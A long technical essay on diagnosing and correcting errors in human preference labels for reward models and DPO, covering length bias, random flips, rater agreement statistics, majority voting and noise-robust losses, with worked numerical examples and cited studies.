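Of the four tendencies, approval of fluent wrong answers is the best supported as an error. Wen and colleagues had an answer key, paid people to be accurate and found large effects in all three set-ups, and the criticism of their training method does not undermine those human judgements. The evidence on confidence also suggests an error, but it comes from one study, in which the researchers supplied their own standard of truth. Both experiments asked people to judge answers individually, so we can only infer, though fairly safely, that the same errors affect choices between two answers. The preference for length appears in far more data, but much of that preference may be a reasonable wish for information. For agreement, the direction of the effect on invalid claims differs between datasets, so a developer would have to measure it in her own.

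## How to tell which kind of error a set of ratings contains

A developer with a set of ratings can see the labels, and often who gave them and when, but not why the raters chose them. Seven tests can narrow down the cause. Most need new labels, because different causes can produce the same pattern in existing ones. The first three tests would give these results for the invented raters described earlier, two groups of whom were about 65% accurate.

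| | Two labels for the same pair match | Both of two raters wrong | Both wrong, if their errors were unrelated | Change in log-odds after lengthening the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased raters | 61% | 7% | 7% | 0 |
| Random flips at 20% | 54% | 13% | 13% | 0 |
| Biased raters, b = 1.5 | 69% | 20% | 12% | −1.5 |

### Repeating a pair

The easiest experiment is to show raters some of their own pairs again a few days later, with the answers in the opposite order. Suppose a rater has a settled opinion about every pair but independently mislabels each one with probability ε. Her two labels for a pair match if she mislabels it both times or neither time, which has probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Random flips therefore lower self-agreement. A systematic error often raises it, because it pushes choices away from an even split. Strategic raters and attackers usually repeat their labels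 too.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If slips alone explained the changes, ε would be 20%. Slips should affect strong and weak preferences equally, but participants repeated 74% of the choices they had called "much better" and only 59% of those they had called "slightly better". Some of the changes probably came from close calls, though with so few pairs the gap could be chance.

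Raters can be consistent with themselves without sharing a standard. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of pairs of answers on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, no score moved by more than one point. Yet they agreed only moderately with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning.

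Low self-agreement is also ambiguous. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators scored prompts about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Slips that were equally likely to raise or lower a score would not produce the 13-point gap, so inconsistent raters don't necessarily add only scatter.

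Repeating 2% of the pairs adds about 2% to the labelling bill. It is harder to know how often unbiased raters should repeat their choices. The table treats every viewing as a fresh draw from the Bradley-Terry model. If disagreement instead comes from 27% of raters who always prefer the other answer, even unbiased raters will repeat their choices nearly every time. Raters may also repeat a choice because they remember it.

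### Comparing with reference labels

A developer can learn little about the cause of rating errors from an overall error rate, so she should choose which pairs to check based on the feature she suspects. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends balancing the checked subset across categories, stratifying it by any subgroups of interest and keeping it out of training. If she suspects answer length, the subgroups would be the pairs in which the wrong answer is longer and those in which the correct answer is longer.

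This greatly reduces the number of checked labels the test needs. Telling the two invented datasets apart by overall accuracy took more than ten thousand checked labels from each. With 50 checked labels in each half, the biased raters' accuracy differs between the halves by 54 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8, while the expected difference under random flips is zero.

The next step is to see whether raters err on the same items. In the table, two biased raters are both wrong on 20% of pairs, whereas unrelated errors would coincide on only 12%. Shared errors can also come from difficulty, since unbiased raters all do worse on close pairs. A better sign of bias is a class of pairs that most raters get wrong. Neither difficulty nor random flips can push accuracy below 50% on average, but a bias larger than the quality gap can. Poisoned or strategic labels can too, but they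 should come mainly from particular accounts or from raters with the same interest.

Reference labels take expert time, and experts make mistakes too. Under the guide, a strong AI model can draft the labels if people then verify them. That is risky when the suspected error is a preference for elaborate answers, because the model may share it. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, and it chose the more elaborate one every time. The strongest models they tested showed little or no such bias.

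### Matched pairs

A matched pair measures b directly. Take a correct and a wrong answer of equal length, then write a second version of the wrong answer that is longer but makes the same claims. Show each version to different raters, in random order on the screen. In the running example, 73% choose the correct answer in the equal-length version and 38% in the other. The log-odds are

ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.0 and ln(0.38 / 0.62) ≈ −0.5.

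The first equals q and the second equals q − b. Subtracting them removes q, which leaves b = 1.5.

With 200 labels per version, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.2. Measuring a weight of 0.4, the size of the length skew in Human-155k, with a standard error of 0.1 would take closer to a thousand labels per version. If the test uses many pairs, the developer should compare the versions within each pair before combining results, because pooling the percentages from easy and hard pairs first makes b look too small.

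Random flips can shrink the estimate but can't create a shift where there was none. If the biased raters also flipped 20% of their labels at random, the two percentages would be 64% and 43%, and the estimate would drop to about 0.9. A strategic rater can produce the same shift as a sincere one, for example if she earns a bonus for agreeing with colleagues and thinks they prefer long answers.

The main difficulty is changing only one feature. Lengthening an answer may also add information, and making a model sound confident may change its error rate, a possibility Hosking and colleagues had to allow for. The result also depends on how an answer is lengthened. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, AI judges gave higher scores to answers padded with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content, but lower scores to answers padded with obvious filler. A developer who tested only filler would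 have concluded that the judges had no preference for length.

### Regressing labels on features

A regression like the one Sharma and colleagues ran on 23 features needs no new labels. A positive weight on length means that raters tend to choose longer answers when the other features are equal. They may do so because length misleads them, because they value it, or because longer answers are better in some way the features don't measure.

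Adding quality to the formula doesn't solve the problem if the labels are the only evidence of quality. Xu and colleagues give every answer its own quality θ and a feature x, which is 1 for elaborate answers and 0 for plain ones. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then

θ_A − θ_B + c (x_A − x_B),

where c plays the part of b. Now raise the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount δ and lower c by δ. When an elaborate answer meets a plain one, the two changes cancel. When two elaborate answers meet, both gain δ, and the difference between them stays the same. Every choice probability is unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine c. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of comparisons by AI judges. They varied c and let the qualities adjust, and the best achievable fit never changed, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

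The fit did change once they wrote a plain and an elaborate version of each answer and required both to have the same quality. This is the matched-pair design again, and the equal-quality requirement provides the added information.

Without this requirement, software will still report a value of c by using an assumption to choose among the equally good fits. A common assumption is that quality is unrelated to the feature, which is reasonable for pairs built so that the worse answer looks attractive. But on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to score higher. Correcting for length there made an AI judge worse at finding the best summaries, reducing the share it found from 52% to 43%.

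A small set of reference labels can show which case applies. In one subset of LLMBar, a benchmark for AI judges, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, but the longer answer was better in only 13%. In another subset, it preferred the longer answer in 55% of pairs and the longer answer was better in 56%, so it did not favor length more than it should have. A developer can make the same comparison for human raters.

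It also helps to run the regression separately for each rater. *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) had three Bangla speakers score how well emojis chosen by eight AI systems captured the emotion of a sentence. The average number of emojis a system used accounted for 79% of the variance between systems' scores. But one rater gave 0.33 points more per extra emoji, another gave 0.09 more, and the third's scores showed no clear effect. Among outputs with equal numbers of emojis, the system that had ranked sixth came first.

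Some extensions of Bradley-Terry include this. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes one, BARP, that gives each rater a separate bias parameter. But the argument about δ still applies, because lowering every rater's weight by δ and raising the quality of the elaborate answers to compensate leaves all the probabilities the same. Without a further assumption, we can learn from such a model that one rater likes elaboration more than another, but not how much all of them like it.

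### Changing what the rater stands to gain

To separate strategic labels from sincere ones, a developer can randomly assign raters to different incentives, for example a bonus for agreeing with colleagues or a flat fee with the same expected value. If raters write down what they expect others to say to earn the bonus, labels will differ between the two groups. Slips and sincere misjudgements should be equally common in both. With 400 independent labels in each group, a difference of 10 percentage points is about three standard errors.

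Equal expected pay matters because money also affects effort. A rater who works more slowly for a higher fee will make fewer slips and may stop using length as a shortcut. Her labels would then change even though she had never misreported anything.

A rater's wish to influence the model is harder to remove. The developer could tell one group that nobody will train on their labels, but the statement has to be true, and raters may not believe it. A change in pay is unlikely to affect an attacker who controls accounts.

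There is some indirect evidence that large errors can be sincere. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted most of the persuasive wrong arguments even though they were offered a bonus for correct decisions. But the study had no group without the bonus, so we can't tell what effect the bonus had.

### Showing the rater the mistake

Suppose raters split evenly between two answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that the answers may be almost equally good, or one may be much better for a reason that few raters notice. A Bradley-Terry fit treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing's model multiplies the quality gap by an attention factor β, so that in the notation used here the rater picks the correct answer with probability

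σ(βq + b d).

Say the correct answer about a drug interaction is much better, with q = 3, but raters barely notice the dangerous omission in the other answer, so β = 0.1. If both answers are equally long, raters choose the correct one 57% of the time. If the wrong answer is longer and b = 1.5, they choose the correct one only 23% of the time. If the developer then points out the omission and this raises β to 1, they choose it 82% of the time, although b hasn't changed. So a rater who changes her mind had missed something, but she may still favor longer answers as much as before.

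The developer should first show the rater her label again, then show her the evidence against it. A rater who slipped will usually correct the label as soon as she sees it, while one who misjudged the answers will need to see the evidence. Strategic raters and attackers may pretend to be persuaded.

Raters may also give in out of politeness. To check for this, the developer can challenge some correct labels with a plausible but irrelevant objection. If raters abandon those labels just as readily, their concessions are little evidence that they recognized a mistake. The test takes a lot of effort because somebody has to find and explain each mistake first, and it works only where the mistake can be demonstrated.

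An easier way to look for varying attention is to check whether the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero, as Bradley-Terry requires. Uneven attention usually breaks this rule, and Xing found violations in Chatbot Arena votes that were too large to be sampling noise. Random flips can also break it. A steady bias fits Bradley-Terry perfectly, so data that pass the check may still contain one.

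### Looking for clusters

An attacker has to submit labels through accounts, and those accounts may share a registration date, a working schedule or an unusual lean on one subject. The developer can measure how strongly errors or one-sided labels concentrate in groups of accounts or hours, then shuffle the account names many times to see how much concentration arises by chance. This test needs no new labels, but it does need rater identities and timestamps, which public datasets often lack. A careful attacker can spread the labels out, and the test will miss small clusters.

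Honest raters can also form clusters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that raters often work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same distressing material. Their labels could shift together when the instructions change or the share of disturbing prompts rises. Before suspecting an attack, a developer should check whether the shift remains after accounting for the topic, the model version and the instructions.

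Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for one such shared condition. They hypothesise that raters under prolonged strain come to favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and delay any practical advice. They make five predictions:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their total exposure to distressing content.
- Models trained on such labels show the pattern mainly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all on neutral questions.
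- Models trained with different groups of raters differ most on distressing prompts.
- On those prompts, the affected models offer more validation for each suggestion of help or coping.
- Where a prompt could call for either a refusal or support, the affected models refuse less often.

The audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each for trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and ambiguous safety cases, and collects at least five answers to each prompt from every model. Automated measures of the answers must first prove reliable, with a kappa above 0.6 against reference annotations for categories and an intraclass correlation above 0.7 for continuous scores. The main test is then whether the gap between answers to distressing and neutral prompts varies across models, with a standardised effect above 0.3 and statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

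There are no results yet on the state of real raters. The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, so it examines a model's answers rather than human labels. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model's training, so even a clear effect would be little evidence about tired people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the pilot as a validation of the measures. Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. A developer who has those records could start with a simpler test that compares labels given to similar pairs early and late in a shift.

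### Why agreement cannot certify labels

Developers often judge a set of ratings by how well the raters agree. In the invented example, this would lead them to choose the worst dataset. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement between two raters exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The matching rates in the first table also apply to two raters with the same choice probabilities. If the correct answer appears equally often on the left and right, chance agreement is 50%, and these rates give a κ of 0.21 for unbiased raters, 0.08 for random flips and 0.39 for biased raters. κ is highest for biased raters because the bias gives them an extra reason to choose the same answer.

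Agreement statistics differ in whether they count one rater being more generous than another as disagreement. The three raters in Sadab and Sakhawat's study had average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The Pearson correlation ignores these differences and was about 0.17 for each pair of raters. Krippendorff's alpha and the version of the intraclass correlation coefficient reported in the study count them as disagreement, and alpha was only 0.014. But if all three raters had added the same amount to the same answers, none of these statistics would have revealed it, because they compare raters only with each other.

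Kappa can also be low when raters hardly ever disagree. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs in a set and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each accepted, so κ was 0. Their agreement on which pairs to accept doesn't show that they would reject the same ones.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, propose a method for checking labels that accounts for shared bias. For each label, it keeps a joint probability distribution over whether the label is correct and whether a bias is making reviewers favour it. Reviewers recognise the truth with strength w, and the shared bias has strength d, both in log-odds. A reviewer supports a correct label with probability σ(w) when there is no bias, and a wrong label with probability σ(d − w) when the bias favours it.

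If d is greater than w, most reviewers support the wrong label. A method that treats their votes as independent evidence will become ever more certain that it is right. If d = 2w, the two probabilities are equal, and further reviews can't distinguish a correct label from a wrong one that the bias supports. Suppose the label starts with a 70% chance of being correct and the bias has a 30% chance of being active. However many reviews arrive, the probability that the label is correct settles at

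0.7 × 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 84%.

JABER therefore compares the cost of another review with that of obtaining a fresh label, sending the case to an arbiter, accepting the existing label or leaving the case unresolved. A fresh label helps if the bias affects labelling and reviewing to different degrees.

Yang and colleagues tested JABER on 40 factual claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The reviewers were AI models that received background notes, some of them misleading. For a claim about *The Hobbit*, the notes gave a publication date one day late. Both the reviewer and the relabelling model followed the notes, and JABER assigned the resulting wrong label a probability of about 76%. It still sent the case to an arbiter, which looked up the evidence independently and restored the correct label.

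JABER improved only slightly on simpler alternatives. It made no errors on the 40 claims, while a version that ignored shared bias made one. Another version, which tracked correctness and bias separately, also made no errors, and its total cost was 2.7% higher than JABER's. With lower penalties for errors and unresolved cases, JABER's cost was 19% higher than that version's. JABER also needs estimates of w and d, which the researchers obtained from 16 other claims.

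In one analysis of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, follow-up AI judgments supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong, so agreement from a second opinion was almost no evidence that the first choice was correct.

### What labels alone cannot show

A rater who keeps choosing longer answers may want correct answers but misjudge which ones are correct, or she may want long answers and identify them accurately. She could also dislike length and always pick the answer she likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any set of goals can produce any behaviour, given some way of turning goals into actions. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because reversing both a person's goals and her way of pursuing them gives an explanation about as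 simple as the original.

Ruling out the odd explanations requires an assumption about the rater that can't be derived from the labels. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions. Under this result, people may still be able to recognise a biased rater, but not from the labels alone.

Even with matched pairs, the developer has to make an assumption about what raters were trying to do. The pairs measure how strongly raters respond to length, but raters who enjoy a fuller explanation respond in the same way as raters who are misled by it. If the developer asked for the correct answer, she can assume that raters were trying to find it and use reference labels to see where they failed.

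The set of trusted labels can be small. Xu and colleagues applied a correction for elaboration only if the corrected scores matched a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores did. With ten or more trusted labels, they never applied the correction in sets where elaboration reflected real quality, although they tested too few sets to rule out an error rate of up to 6%. With 40, they applied it in 59% of trials where elaboration was misleading.

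## What averaging and noise-robust losses correct and what they leave

Developers often treat wrong labels as noise. They can ask several raters about each pair and combine the votes, or keep one label per pair and train with a noise-robust loss, which is designed to give the right result despite random label flips. Both remedies work on random flips, but in the running example, where the correct answer leads by q = 1, both can make a length bias of b = 1.5 worse.

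### Averaging several raters

Suppose k raters judge the same pair. Each picks the correct answer with probability p, and the choices of any two raters have correlation ρ. On average, a share p of the votes goes to the correct answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of that share as

(p(1 − p) / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. If ρ is positive, it levels off at p(1 − p)ρ. The votes of k correlated raters therefore scatter as much as those of a smaller panel of independent raters, whose size is the effective number of raters:

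k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kish's correction, applied here to a single panel, again gives the effective number of independent voters, which never exceeds 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at ρ = 0.1, even a thousand voters are worth only about ten independent ones.

The variance measures how far the vote tends to fall from p, so reducing it helps only if p is above 50%. The table shows how often a majority picks the correct answer when raters judge each pair independently of one another.

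| | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips at 20%, all pairs | 64% | 75% | over 99% |
| Biased raters, wrong answer longer | 38% | 28% | under 1% |
| Biased raters, correct answer longer | 92% | over 99% | almost 100% |
| Biased raters, all pairs | 65% | 64% | about 50% |

A developer who pays five biased raters per pair gets slightly fewer correct labels than one who pays a single rater. *Odds Law* has a theorem that covers both datasets. Let S stand for whatever affects all voters at once, and p(S) for their chance of being right given S. If they vote independently once S is fixed, then as the panel grows, the chance that the majority is wrong tends to

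P(p(S) < 1/2).

In the example, S indicates which of the two answers is longer. Biased raters have p(S) below one half for half of the pairs, so their majority vote is wrong half the time. With random flips, p(S) is 64% for every pair, and the majority's errors disappear.

The theorem also implies that a large panel can still find the right answer when a shared bias lowers raters' accuracy but leaves it above 50%. If b were 0.4, about the size of the length skew in Human-155k, raters would still choose a correct answer with a lead of 1 about 65% of the time, and a large panel would almost always get it right. On pairs with a lead below 0.4, the same bias would push accuracy below 50%, and the majority would usually choose the wrong answer.

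The error also depends on how the developer uses the votes. If she trains on all five labels for each pair, the reward model learns the same log-odds as before, but more precisely. For the biased raters, these are −0.5 when the wrong answer is longer. If she keeps only the majority verdict, the recorded probability that the right answer wins falls to 28% and the log-odds fall to about −0.95, nearly doubling the error.

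Averaging can remove biases that raters do not share. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) splits an evaluator's bias into a part shared by all evaluators, a part shared by members of the same panel, and a part specific to that evaluator. Only the last part averages out, along with chance variation. If half the raters favor longer answers with b = 1.5 and the other half dislike them just as strongly, with b = −1.5, the raters choose the correct answer 65% of the time on average, whichever answer is longer. Their opposing biases then act like random flips, which a majority vote of a large panel corrects.

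A developer can sometimes collect ratings in a way that makes a bias cancel out. In a catalogue of known effects, Arbuzov notes that showing each pair in both orders cancels a judge's preference for the first position but not a preference for wordy answers, because the longer answer is longer in either position.

Hiring more people with the same training does much less. In Arbuzov's example, the biases of twelve evaluators have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their ratings reduces chance variation to 29% of one evaluator's, but it reduces the variable part of their bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. Their average rating is therefore steadier than one person's but almost as biased.

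### How many independent votes a panel contains

Most measurements of the effective number come from AI judges, which developers now often use alongside or instead of people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers a thousand questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

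The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some questions being harder than others. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, when less than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. On a separate set of 1,000 preference pairs, the panel was equivalent to two independent votes and did slightly worse than its best member, 92.7% against 95.5%.

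Kohli also tested methods that weight the judges' votes. One, from the statisticians Dawid and Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from how often the judges agree, without an answer key. Another weights judges by their measured accuracy. At best, these methods closed 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, and on the first task Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a simple majority vote. This can happen when most judges share a mistake, because a judge who avoids it disagrees with the others and looks unreliable.

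Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. That is better than the AI panel, but the human majority defined the correct answer, so the estimate cannot include mistakes that most people share, which are the errors that matter most here.

Ignoring correlation also makes conclusions look firmer than they are. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight models voted on 100 pairs of answers. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the score fell to 1.52 when each pair counted as one observation. The ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges overall, and 3.4 on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

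An effective number of raters can still overstate how accurate a biased panel is. In the running example, the biased raters' errors have a correlation of 0.33 across all pairs, because they cluster on pairs where the wrong answer is longer. By the formula, 101 such raters are equivalent to about three independent ones. But a majority of three independent raters who are each right 65% of the time would be right 72% of the time, while the actual panel's majority is right 50% of the time. If the developer looked only at pairs where the wrong answer is longer, she would find no correlation. The formula would then give an effective number of 101, even though the majority would be wrong on over 99% of those pairs.

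### A loss that undoes random flips

With one label per pair there is nothing to average, so researchers have tried to correct for flipped labels during training. Much of this work uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO inverts the exact solution for RLHF to express an answer's reward in terms of the model being trained. The reward is 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the base model, plus a constant that cancels within a pair. DPO then adjusts the new model until these implied rewards fit the labels.

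Chowdhury and colleagues designed their correction for DPO, and it applies equally to a separate reward model. Write z for the reward of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser, and ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) for the ordinary loss. If a rater meant to give a label with gap z, the dataset contains that label with probability 1 − ε and its reverse, with gap −z, with probability ε. The aim is a new loss L whose average over the flips equals the ordinary loss on the intended label:

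(1 − ε) L(z) + ε L(−z) = ℓ(z).

The same must hold with z and −z exchanged. These two equations have one solution:

L(z) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Statisticians call such a loss unbiased because it is right on average, not because the raters are unbiased. At ε = 0.2, the loss is 1.33 ℓ(z) − 0.33 ℓ(−z), so each label counts as one and a third votes for the recorded winner and minus a third of a vote for the loser. A flipped label therefore causes more error than it would without the correction, but the unflipped labels also get more weight and outnumber the flipped ones, so the effects of the flips cancel on average.

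The correction has a price. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned parameters is at most of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d / n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. The full result is for models that are linear in their features, and it assumes that the base model's answers cover the relevant features well. To match the accuracy of clean data, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

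Label smoothing, an older remedy, looks similar but has a plus sign:

(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z).

Label smoothing makes the model less confident in every label. If A wins with probability p in the dataset, a model trained with smoothing rate ε learns to predict (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), as if a second round of random flips had been added to the raters' errors. Smoothing can keep a model from fitting individual bad labels too closely, but it does not restore the rewards the raters intended.

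Chowdhury and colleagues compared the losses on film reviews. A small language model wrote the reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and the researchers reversed 40% of the preference labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing, and 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as DPO on clean labels. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the correction raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94. The correction therefore works in practice as well as in theory when labels are flipped at random and the flip rate is known.

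### What the correction does to a biased label

Ordinary training with endless data learns the recorded probability p. Under the corrected loss, the average over all labels for a pair is the same as an ordinary loss in which p has become

(p − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

The correction multiplies each probability's distance from 50% by 1/(1 − 2ε). Random flips had shrunk that distance by the same factor, so the correction restores 64% to 73%. A systematic error has moved the probability to the wrong side of 50%, and the correction moves it further in that direction. For the pairs in which the wrong answer is longer, the probability falls from 38% to 30%, and the log-odds fall from −0.5 to about −0.87.

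A developer could easily make this mistake. The biased labels are about 65% accurate overall. If she knew that unbiased raters would reach 73% and attributed the whole shortfall to random flips, she would estimate a flip rate of 17%, close to the true rate in the other dataset.

The next table shows the results of training on each set of labels, for pairs in which the wrong answer is longer. The values come from the exact solution with β = 4 and ε = 0.2 in both remedies, starting from a base model that gives the two answers equally often.

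| Labels and loss | Learned probability that raters choose the correct answer | Log-odds | Trained model gives the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 73% | 1.0 | 98% |
| Random flips, ordinary loss | 64% | 0.57 | 91% |
| Random flips, corrected loss | 73% | 1.0 | 98% |
| Random flips, label smoothing | 58% | 0.34 | 79% |
| Biased labels, ordinary loss | 38% | −0.5 | 12% |
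| Biased labels, corrected loss | 30% | −0.87 | 3% |
| Biased labels, label smoothing | 43% | −0.30 | 23% |

Label smoothing does the least harm on the biased labels, but only because it shrinks every reward difference, including the correct ones. It never changes which answer has the higher reward. Real training would only approximate these percentages.

The corrected loss can have no finite minimum when the bias favors the correct answer. When the correct answer is longer, biased raters choose it 92% of the time, and the formula turns 92% into 121%. Since no probability can exceed one, training can keep lowering the loss by raising the longer answer's reward without limit. In ordinary DPO, a label's weight in the gradient shrinks as the model comes to agree with the label. The correction adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to that weight, or 0.33 at ε = 0.2, and relies on flipped labels to offset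 it. If more than a share 1 − ε of the labels agree, there are too few opposing labels to do so. In practice, training stops after a set number of steps, but the reward for length may have grown considerably by then.

A smaller ε keeps the learned log-odds from growing without limit but still magnifies the bias. If the developer assumes a flip rate of only 5% and the raters made no slips, the learned log-odds become −0.56 when the wrong answer is longer and 3.52 when the correct one is. These values imply a quality gap of 1.48 instead of 1 and a length weight of 2.04 instead of 1.5.

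A noise-corrected loss does not remove the bias, even when it uses an accurate flip rate. Suppose the biased raters also flip 20% of their labels at random, so that the labels favor the correct answer 43% of the time when it is shorter. The corrected loss recovers 38%, the rate at which the raters intended to choose it. The random flips had weakened the bias in the data, and the correction removes that effect. As a result, the correct answer's share in the trained model falls from 23% to 12%.

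*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) extends robust training to asymmetric flips, where one of the two labels is reversed more often than the other. It proves that for preference pairs this case reduces to the symmetric one, because the order of the answers is arbitrary. The result covers raters who make more mistakes when the better answer is on one particular side of the screen. It doesn't correct length bias, for the same reason that showing the pairs in both orders didn't.

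Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared flipping some labels at random with flipping them according to answer length, so that shorter answers tended to win. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, using ordinary DPO, Dr.DPO (a version that guards against worst-case noise) and their own method, GAPO. GAPO slightly perturbs the model in a direction that weakens its preferences, and gives less weight to the pairs whose preferences weaken most. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each trained model ranked correctly.

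| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, random | Dr.DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

Dr.DPO beats ordinary DPO at every rate of random flips. With length-based flips, it helps at 10% but falls below DPO from 20% onwards, and at 40% it does worse than guessing. GAPO does better with length-based flips, though at 40% it is no better than DPO. Dr.DPO's loss differs from Chowdhury and colleagues', so the result doesn't test their formula, but it shows that a loss that is robust to random flips can still fail when the flips depend on length.

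Differences of two or three points between scores may be chance, because DPO's accuracy under length-based flips doesn't fall steadily as the flips increase. The test labels also come from people, who may favour long answers, so some of the apparent damage from teaching a model to prefer short answers could reflect disagreement with the labellers' preference for length.

### Flip rates that depend on the answers

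The obvious reply is that nobody has to assume a single flip rate. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the rate vary from pair to pair. Their method, FA-DPO, gives each pair x its own flip probability,

ε(x) = σ(ω · h(x) + ω₀),

where h(x) is a list of features of the pair and the weights ω are learned. If the model predicts the recorded choice with probability p before flips, the loss is

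−log[(1 − ε(x)) p + ε(x)(1 − p)].

Training alternates between the flip model and the language model. When ε(x) is one half, the label has no effect on training, and above one half the method treats it as reversed.

The features include length, how predictable the text is to the model, and the size of the gap between the two rewards. For each, FA-DPO uses the pair's average and the absolute difference between the answers. These values can show that one answer is 200 words longer, but not whether the rater chose it. Xu, Ye and colleagues include length because longer answers are more tiring to compare, which may lead to more errors. They chose features that stay the same if the two answers are swapped, since the order within a corrupted pair can be arbitrary. In the running example, the difference in length is the same in both halves of the data, so the length feature would give them the same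 flip rate.

A model of this length bias has to shift the log-odds of the raters' choices, because flips cannot reproduce those choices even if the flip rate depends on which answer is longer. When the wrong answer is longer, a flip rate of about three quarters would lower the share of correct choices from the unbiased 73% to the observed 38%. When the correct answer is longer, raters choose it 92% of the time, but flips can only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%, so the flip rate would have to be negative.

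FA-DPO's account of raters also leaves out systematic errors. It assumes that a rater first labels according to her true intention and that something, such as a distraction or a malicious edit, then corrupts the label. Xu, Ye and colleagues write that noise usually comes from such external factors rather than from errors in human decisions. A rater who sincerely mistakes the longer answer for the better one has expressed her intention, so her label is correct under this account.

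FA-DPO does very well in its own tests. The researchers built an artificial flip model from features of the pairs and reversed every label whose flip score exceeded 0.8, setting the total share of reversed labels between 10% and 40%. They then checked how well the trained models ranked clean test pairs. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels reversed, a one-billion-parameter model scored 52% with ordinary DPO, 48% with Chowdhury and colleagues' fixed-rate loss and 71% with FA-DPO. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 65%, 64% and 79%. The fixed-rate loss helped the smaller model at lower flip rates, adding about four points at 10%, and hurt it only at 40%.

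FA-DPO had an advantage because the artificial flips followed much the same kind of rule that it fits. The flips were also easier to find than a shared preference would be, because they depended on how much the answers differed and so reversed votes for longer and shorter answers alike. On the original UltraFeedback labels, with no added flips, FA-DPO ranked test pairs better than DPO (73% against 68%), but judges preferred the two models' answers to the starting model's about equally often (66.9% and 67.0%).

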